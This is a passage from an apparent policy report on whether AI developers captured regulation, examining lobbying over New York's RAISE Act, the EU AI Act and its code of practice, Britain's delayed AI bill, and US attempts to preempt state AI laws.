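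Drafts alone can't show who proposed a deletion. For New York's audits, a log of the sponsors' meetings between 3 and 9 June, along with any edits they received, would probably be enough to establish who did. The case for capture would be strong if a trade group sent wording that removed the audits and the sponsors copied it without consulting anyone else, but weak if the sponsors dropped the audits because the attorney general's staff thought the clause unworkable. In California the relevant letters may already exist, in which case legislators would only need to release them.

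Publishing Hochul's draft would show whether she took any wording from a company instead of from SB 53, but the text may reveal little about why she chose it, because so much of it was copied from SB 53. Internal memos would be more useful. A memo from the summer of 2025 recommending a common standard with California would suggest that she had decided before the autumn campaign, while a sudden change after the super PAC's attacks would suggest that the attacks had worked. Even a perfect log would leave out some of this pressure, because a governor doesn't have to meet a super PAC to notice what it is doing to someone else.

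New York could publish the governor's proposed edits on the day she signs a bill, together with a list of the outside groups that suggested wording. The negotiations would stay private until then, which makes it easier for both sides to compromise. The public would still have time to object, because the legislature has to vote on the chapter amendment afterwards. For the RAISE Act, disclosure on 19 December would have given people almost three weeks to read the new text before the sponsors filed it. The list would need to cover suggestions made by phone or message as well as in meetings, or lobbyists would soon avoid meetings to stay off it.

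## The EU AI Act and Britain's delayed AI bill

The European Union makes laws in stages, and companies can lobby at each one. The European Commission proposes a text, the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) decide how they want to amend it, and the three negotiate a final version. After the AI Act passed in 2024, experts wrote a code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models could comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act.

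Several European governments also wanted domestic AI developers that could compete with American ones. A minister who asked for lighter rules may therefore have been doing a company a favour or pursuing industrial policy, and either motive could have led to the same legal text.

### OpenAI's white paper

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its intended use. Software for screening job applicants would be "high-risk" and face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because people can use the same model for both. In 2022 legislators considered treating such models as high-risk, and OpenAI lobbied against this. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the lobbying, based on Commission records obtained under freedom-of-information rules.

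Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. A Commission source recalled that they worried about overregulation but did not say what good regulation would look like. That September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper with more specific requests. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself and opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. It wanted to make safety updates without a long official assessment each time, and it asked for exemptions for modest uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

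The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Legislators also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But the text was Parliament's negotiating position, not the final law, and it gave developers of "foundation models" separate duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI said it supported that separate category and had written the paper at policymakers' request.

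Some of this looks like useful advice. The amendment could have covered almost anything a chatbot writes, and a long assessment could delay the repair of a dangerous fault. OpenAI had more to gain from its argument about GPT-3, which would have left the heaviest duties with the businesses that used the model. Google and Microsoft had made the same argument, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI's paper contributed. The paper was unpublished until Perrigo obtained it, so critics could not answer it while legislators were rewriting the bill.

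### Three governments and two start-ups

By the autumn of 2023, negotiators had made progress on a tiered system with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected this system under pressure from their own AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). They wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). Their proposal would also have required developers to publish a model card, a document explaining how a model works, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

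The companies with most to gain were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, traced their access to ministers. Mistral, which had only 22 employees, met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding in April 2023. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and the highest level of the state had made an announcement based on it the next. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating uses of AI instead of models, and the German government took up the same position.

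Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, co-founded Mistral and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory says he had an outsized influence on the French position. It also reports that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues or owning shares in technology companies, and that his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. It cites no finding that he broke the restrictions. In the French Senate, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused him and Mistral of trying to weaken the Act, according to PYMNTS.

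O told an Assemblée nationale inquiry under oath in May 2026 that his views had not changed since he was a minister (*Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). This seems to contradict his 2022 statement that "we need more regulation", but he told the inquiry that he still supported strict rules for risky uses. He objected to regulating a model by its computing power when people might use it to study clouds or recommend cat videos. He also regretted the recent delay to the high-risk rules, although his new company sells educational AI to parents and would have to follow them. That is some evidence that his opinions don't simply follow his investments, but he still had a serious conflict of interest in 2023, even if he was sincere.

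The final Act was considerably stricter than the three governments had proposed.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Risk assessments, safeguards against illegal content, disclosure of copyrighted training material | Model cards and codes of conduct | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
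| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with exemptions for many open ones; extra duties above 10^25 computing operations |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

The EU AI Act's extra duties begin at a tenth of the computing-power threshold set by California, New York and Illinois. Corporate Europe Observatory still called the result a major victory for the largest developers, because negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding requirements, such as checks on fundamental rights. It noted that GPT-4 was the only model above the Act's threshold in March 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us".

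Both start-ups therefore got a law they could accept, but their governments failed to keep binding duties and fines out of it. The evidence that companies influenced the French and German positions is fairly good, but the evidence that they influenced the Act as a whole is weaker, because Parliament and the other governments resisted.

In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. If it had, the lobbying served Microsoft poorly, because the only model above the threshold belonged to its partner OpenAI. But ministers who defended Mistral as an alternative to American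 companies would have wanted to know about the talks.

### How experts and companies wrote the code

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a convenient way to show compliance. Thirteen independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act gives model providers a leading role in this work and other groups a supporting one. Some of the inequality between them therefore came from legislators, not from the officials running the process.

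*Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that model providers attended separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Nearly half of the companies on the reported list, fifteen in all, were American. About 350 other organisations could attend plenaries and working groups, but they had to submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they wanted answered. During meetings, they couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Sources said that officials never circulated minutes of the providers' workshops, despite a promise to do so. Civil-society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

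Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. According to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That denial is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. Such workshops can still be sensible, because developers know which tests are practical and might not discuss unreleased models in front of competitors' customers. Withholding the minutes is harder to defend, since even a shortened version would have let outsiders challenge what the companies said.

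The Commission had also hired consultants with ties to developers to help run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, where small choices could matter. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two campaign groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The Commission could settle much of the question by releasing the consultants' declarations and comparing their summaries with the original comments.

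### What changed between drafts

Google and Microsoft argued in confidential lobbying papers sent to EU member states that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one. Their wording was identical, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and the third draft of the code made the change. The table compares this clause and two copyright clauses with the final code.

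| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to assess | Optional to assess | Not one of four risks that signatories must always assess, but they must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Training data from third parties | Copyright checks | Reasonable efforts to obtain information | No separate duty |
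| Copyright infringement by the model | Ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output | Safeguards against infringing output and a ban on infringing uses |

The drafters had a legal argument for the change on discrimination. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow, because the Act's preamble includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the law agreed, telling the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

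Their protest shows what some of the legislators had intended. Together with the matching lobbying papers, it makes this the best evidence of corporate influence in the European case. The evidence would be stronger if the companies were known to have made the same request to the drafters, and if the final code had kept the change in full. Birhane and colleagues cite the code as an example of capture and describe human-rights protections as optional. That description fits the third draft better than the final text.

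The US mission to the EU also lobbied against the code in a letter to the Commission, and the same members of Parliament complained of pressure from both American companies and the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025). Drafters might have softened the text to avoid a trade dispute, regardless of what Google wanted.

By March 2026, 24 providers had signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Amazon and Microsoft also signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, having called an earlier draft "regulatory overreach", but it must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The code would be worth little without signatures, which gave the largest developers bargaining power even without special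 workshops. One civil-society participant said the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, but "enough to get them to sign".

### The simplification law

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Siemens, Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). The Polish government had also suggested a pause in June, and the Czech government called for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay in November as part of a wider "digital omnibus".

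The companies got only part of what they asked for. Parliament approved the AI changes on 16 June 2026, and they took effect on 27 July.

| Rules | Original start | Start under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Watermarks from generative systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
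| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | No change |

The law also narrows the definition of a safety component, which brings fewer systems into the high-risk category, and gives medium-sized companies some of the relief that small ones already had. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it. But the law also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of real people without their consent, and it widens the AI Office's powers, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission proposed changes to data-protection law in the same package, and these were still under negotiation when the AI part took effect.

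Parliament and the member states' governments amended the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted to remove companies' staff-training duty and delay the watermarking requirement for existing systems until February 2027. Legislators kept a weaker version of the duty and shortened the delay by two months.

The official reason for postponing the high-risk rules, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. This was true. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the required standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Without standards, a hospital supplier would have to guess what counts as adequate testing.

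But technology companies were helping to write those standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the European bodies responsible were heavily skewed towards the industry. A company that wanted to delay the rules could have done so by arguing over every sentence in a committee. There is no public evidence that any company did this, and standards for new technology are often late. Committee minutes showing who objected, how often and on what grounds would help to establish whether companies deliberately caused delays.

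People who think Europe overregulates AI weren't satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said the EU had only gained time. OpenAI (2026) welcomed the easier deadlines as help for "local players", though its own duties as a model developer had not changed.

### What the lobbying register leaves out

The EU's transparency register gives only a rough idea of how much companies spent lobbying on the AI Act. By October 2025, technology companies and their trade associations were declaring about €151 million a year in EU lobbying, up a third from €113 million in 2023, according to a count by two campaign groups. Meta declared the most, about €10 million. These figures cover every digital issue, including competition and privacy, and companies estimate the costs themselves.

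Corporate Europe Observatory also found that 78% of the meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The share shows who had access, but some of those companies were customers or rivals of AI developers.

The EU register also leaves out lobbying of national governments, so Mistral's dinner with Macron and Aleph Alpha's meetings with German ministers would not appear in it. Spending is a particularly poor measure of influence here, since a start-up with 22 employees may have shaped the French position more than Meta did with the largest lobbying budget in Brussels.

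### Company pressure or industrial policy

Industrial policy explains the threshold much better than it explains the third draft of the code. A government trying to build up European developers would want rules that bind OpenAI and spare Mistral, and in early 2024 only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains the three governments' opposition as essentially an attempt to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But the third draft made discrimination checks optional, which helped Google and Microsoft at least as much as any European company.

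Timing is weaker evidence. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's series of meetings, an internal memo in Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press coverage. The Commission's 2021 proposal was already based on regulating uses instead of models. Neither government needed a start-up to come up with its position, although the start-ups may have made ministers hold to it more firmly.

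Ministers could also have sincerely believed that rules were holding Europe back. The Commission presented its simplification plans as a way to strengthen competitiveness, echoing a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. The industry's statements only partly support this theory. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that Mensch said in early 2025 that Europe's main problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. A few months later, his company signed the letter asking for a two-year pause. O told the French inquiry that the biggest obstacle was money. Regulation can be a burden without being the main one. Still, a government that wanted European champions could have focused more on capital markets and less on model cards.

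An elected government's industrial policy is closer to capture if a company prompted it by misleading ministers, for instance by stressing its own independence while negotiating with Microsoft. French and German briefing papers from September to November 2023 would show what ministers knew and whether officials had advised them to accept binding rules. For the code, the most useful record would be one written before the members of Parliament complained, giving the drafters' reasons for moving discrimination to the optional list.

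### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The government repeated the promise more vaguely in the King's Speech that July, but it had not introduced a dedicated AI bill by early December 2026.

The government's reasons for delaying the AI bill have changed. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. That June it reported a further delay of at least a year because Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill in September 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come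 first. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks.

Each of these reasons is plausible without capture. British rules alone would have limited force over companies based in California, and copyright is a hard problem. Ministers also wanted American investment, and in September 2025 American technology companies pledged £31 billion alongside a technology agreement between the two governments. But a country can pass a law while it negotiates a treaty, so international talks don't fully explain the wait. Developers could also have influenced the British decision indirectly, if they helped persuade the American government to oppose regulation and British ministers then followed its position.

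In October 2026, ministers used a separate cyber-security bill to seek powers to inspect AI companies, which counts against the idea that developers control the government. Ministers have never published a draft of the AI bill, so researchers can't take the comparison much further. The committee could ask for the versions officials prepared in 2024 and 2025, and any company comments on them, and report whether the bill stalled over copyright, relations with Washington or a developer's objections.

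## The fight to override state AI laws

The EU AI Act gives developers one set of rules for 27 countries, because member states generally can't add their own on matters the Act covers. In return, developers face binding duties and fines. Developers began pressing for similar uniformity in the United States in 2025, but the first proposals in Congress would have required almost nothing of them in return. Critics call this corrosive capture because states had written nearly all the binding American AI rules, and Congress would have cancelled them without writing any of its own.

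### What one rule is worth to a developer

The obvious attraction of overriding state AI laws is avoiding fifty sets of paperwork. For frontier developers, that benefit is modest so far. New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's law, so a large developer can use the same documents to meet many of the requirements in all three states.

The risk of a much stricter law probably matters more. A developer sells the same model across the country, and if one big state bans its release, building a separate version for that state may not be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state independently has a 5% chance of passing such a law in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If only Congress could pass one, the developer would face a 5% risk and have one legislature to lobby. States copy each other, so the chance of at least one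 state ban would be below 92%, but still far above 5%.

There is also a public argument for uniformity. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told a House subcommittee that the lack of a clear national framework threatened small businesses, national security and economic growth. On the other side, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes states as "laboratories of democracy" trying different approaches. Other states can avoid a state rule that turns out badly, but a bad federal rule applies to everyone until Congress fixes it.

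### What the companies asked for

In March 2025 the White House collected proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership in which developers would work with a federal body on security and testing in exchange for relief from state rules on frontier models. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models and for rules aimed at particular uses of AI. Meta also wanted protection from state rules and argued at length for open models.

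Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to set the rules for developing models and leave states to police harmful uses. That December it also proposed that federal law require developers to publish basic facts about each model, a much lighter requirement than California's law imposes.

Anthropic's submission focused on testing, security and export controls. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". He proposed a federal transparency standard that could supersede state laws. Anthropic therefore wanted uniform rules eventually, as its rivals did, but wanted federal duties in place first.

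Microsoft's position is less clear. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium, but Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly warned that opposing regulation would hold the field back.

These differences partly reflect commercial interests, since Anthropic already published safety documents and Meta gave its models away. OpenAI's offer came closest of the early ones to an exchange, but a company could leave the voluntary partnership and the state laws would still be overridden.

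### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added to the year's main budget bill a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most laws specific to AI for ten years. It applied to laws on hiring software and deepfakes as well as frontier models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was one of its main defenders. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no.

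The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if each provision affects federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions. She then abandoned it and moved to delete the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

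If the industry controlled Congress, it would not have lost so heavily on something it wanted so much. But the margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to delete the clause once his compromise had collapsed, and few senators had reason to defend it when it was already lost. The House had also passed the clause, partly because some members hadn't noticed it.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump publicly backed the attempt, but negotiators dropped the clause in early December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "rushed attempt to sneak preemption through Congress". Carson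 also helps to lead Public First, one of the two rival super PAC networks, so he was not a neutral observer. Still, both attempts attached the ban to a bill that members had other strong reasons to pass, which suggests that its supporters doubted it could pass alone.

### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December, days after the second failure, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It worked through several agencies:

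- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance as unlawful restrictions on trade between states.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list state laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose broadband money left over after building networks, and agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when a state law that changes a model's truthful output conflicts with the federal ban on deception.
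- Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, had to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. Trump told them to leave certain subjects to the states, including child safety.

Only Congress, a court or a federal agency acting under powers Congress gave it can override a state law, so a president can't do it by executive order. The argument about interstate trade is uncertain, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The funding conditions may have put more pressure on states, since a state can lose money while it waits for a judge to decide whether the conditions were legal.

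The order did not stop state laws on frontier AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed a stricter law in 2026. The order may have discouraged other states from introducing bills, but that effect is difficult to measure.

In one way, the order is stronger evidence of capture than the moratorium. Developers who had failed to persuade both chambers of Congress got much of what they wanted from a few officials, one of whom, Sacks, was a technology investor. But Trump had promised lighter AI regulation before voters elected him, and under Carpenter and Moss's standard, keeping such a promise isn't in itself evidence of capture. That defence is weakened because Congress, which voters also elected, had just refused to do the same thing. Drafts of the order and any company comments on them would show whether developers shaped its terms or simply liked them.

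### The bills of 2026

The bargaining had changed by June 2026, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden certain state laws for three years and created federal requirements for frontier developers. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could reach the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said it should not pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

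Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of part of the draft. The table compares the act with the state laws it would displace, using the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

| Subject | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audits | Illinois only, from 2028 | All large frontier developers |
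| Theft of model weights | In New York, reportable only if it causes death or injury | Reportable in itself |
| Maximum ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None without a breach of other duties | Commerce secretary may suspend it for 45 days, or 90 after a full finding |
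| Revenue at which the main duties begin | Above $500 million | Above $50 million, with at least $1 billion spent on AI development |

On these points, the federal bill is stricter than the laws it would replace. A violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, the maximum in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. Because developers would choose their own verifiers, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

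In return, developers would get uniform rules and a fixed procedure for emergency restrictions. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through the bill's emergency orders, which developers could challenge in court. Anthropic in particular had reason to value a fixed procedure after the export controls of June 2026.

The bill leaves some gaps. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a lot of risk. The June draft had protections for whistleblowers, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none. The omission could be a concession to developers, or it may be due to committee boundaries, since the sponsors built the new bill only from the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department.

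*What They're Saying*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, collects ten favourable reactions to the FRONTIER Act, none from a developer. Several came from groups that campaign for AI safety, so it is hard to describe the bill as one the industry wrote for itself. Three came from Fathom and AVERI, which promote outside verification of AI and might have liked the bill partly for that reason. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since.

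In the Senate, Cruz, Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a different deal. Developers would have to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as help with biological weapons (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted mandatory testing by the national laboratories. The talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

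One of Rozen's sources was a lobbyist involved in the negotiations. The public had no text to read yet, so at least one outside lobbyist knew more about the bill than the people it was meant to protect. This is normal in Congress, but it means a duty can be removed from a bill before the public learns it was there.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, would pass in the first months of 2027. Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If Democrats reached 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House, as Hashim thought they might, an override would still need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

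The veto gives opponents of strict rules a strong position. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for light regulation that both sides could accept. But if the two sides can't agree, the state laws stay in force, so developers have a reason to accept some federal duties.

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed a different arrangement. They published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could go further (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would then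 have federal duties without the uniformity they wanted, so their response should be informative.

As of early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state frontier laws. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

### Terms that would separate an exchange from a removal

Sincere belief could explain much of the support for preemption. Thierer and other free-market writers have opposed state technology rules on principle, and many politicians think a patchwork of state laws would help China. These beliefs and a company's wish to escape regulation can produce the same speeches, but they might lead people to accept different terms. Someone who mainly wants uniform rules should accept a national version of California's law, which large developers already follow. Someone worried about China should object much less to incident reports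 than to a long wait before each release. Supporters who rejected even those duties would be asking to remove regulation, whatever their reasons.

When federal rules take effect matters as well as what they require. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If state laws lapsed as soon as the president signed a federal law and the federal rules arrived two years later, developers would have few state or federal duties in the meantime. AVERI wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would prevent this gap.

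The ban on state rules could also outlast the federal transparency rules offered in exchange for it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill, points out that nothing in the bill makes the ban depend on those rules. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has often sued to overturn technology laws on free-speech grounds. If a court struck down the federal rules after such a lawsuit, the ban would remain, and unlike the three-year version in the June draft, it would have no end date. Developers would then have much of what the Senate refused them in 2025, at least for frontier models.

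The 2025 moratorium covered nearly every kind of state AI law and put no federal rules in their place. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules only where it sets federal duties, which are transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It would preserve state laws on child protection and on businesses that use AI. It would also let state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, which a federal government friendly to developers could otherwise leave unenforced.

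By these measures, the FRONTIER Act is mostly an exchange, but it has a serious flaw. Congress could fix the flaw by adding a sentence that revives state laws if the federal duties end. This clause would place no burden on developers while those duties remained in force. If Congress included it in a draft and then dropped it after a developer's private request, that would be good evidence that the developer had always wanted state laws removed rather than exchanged for federal duties.
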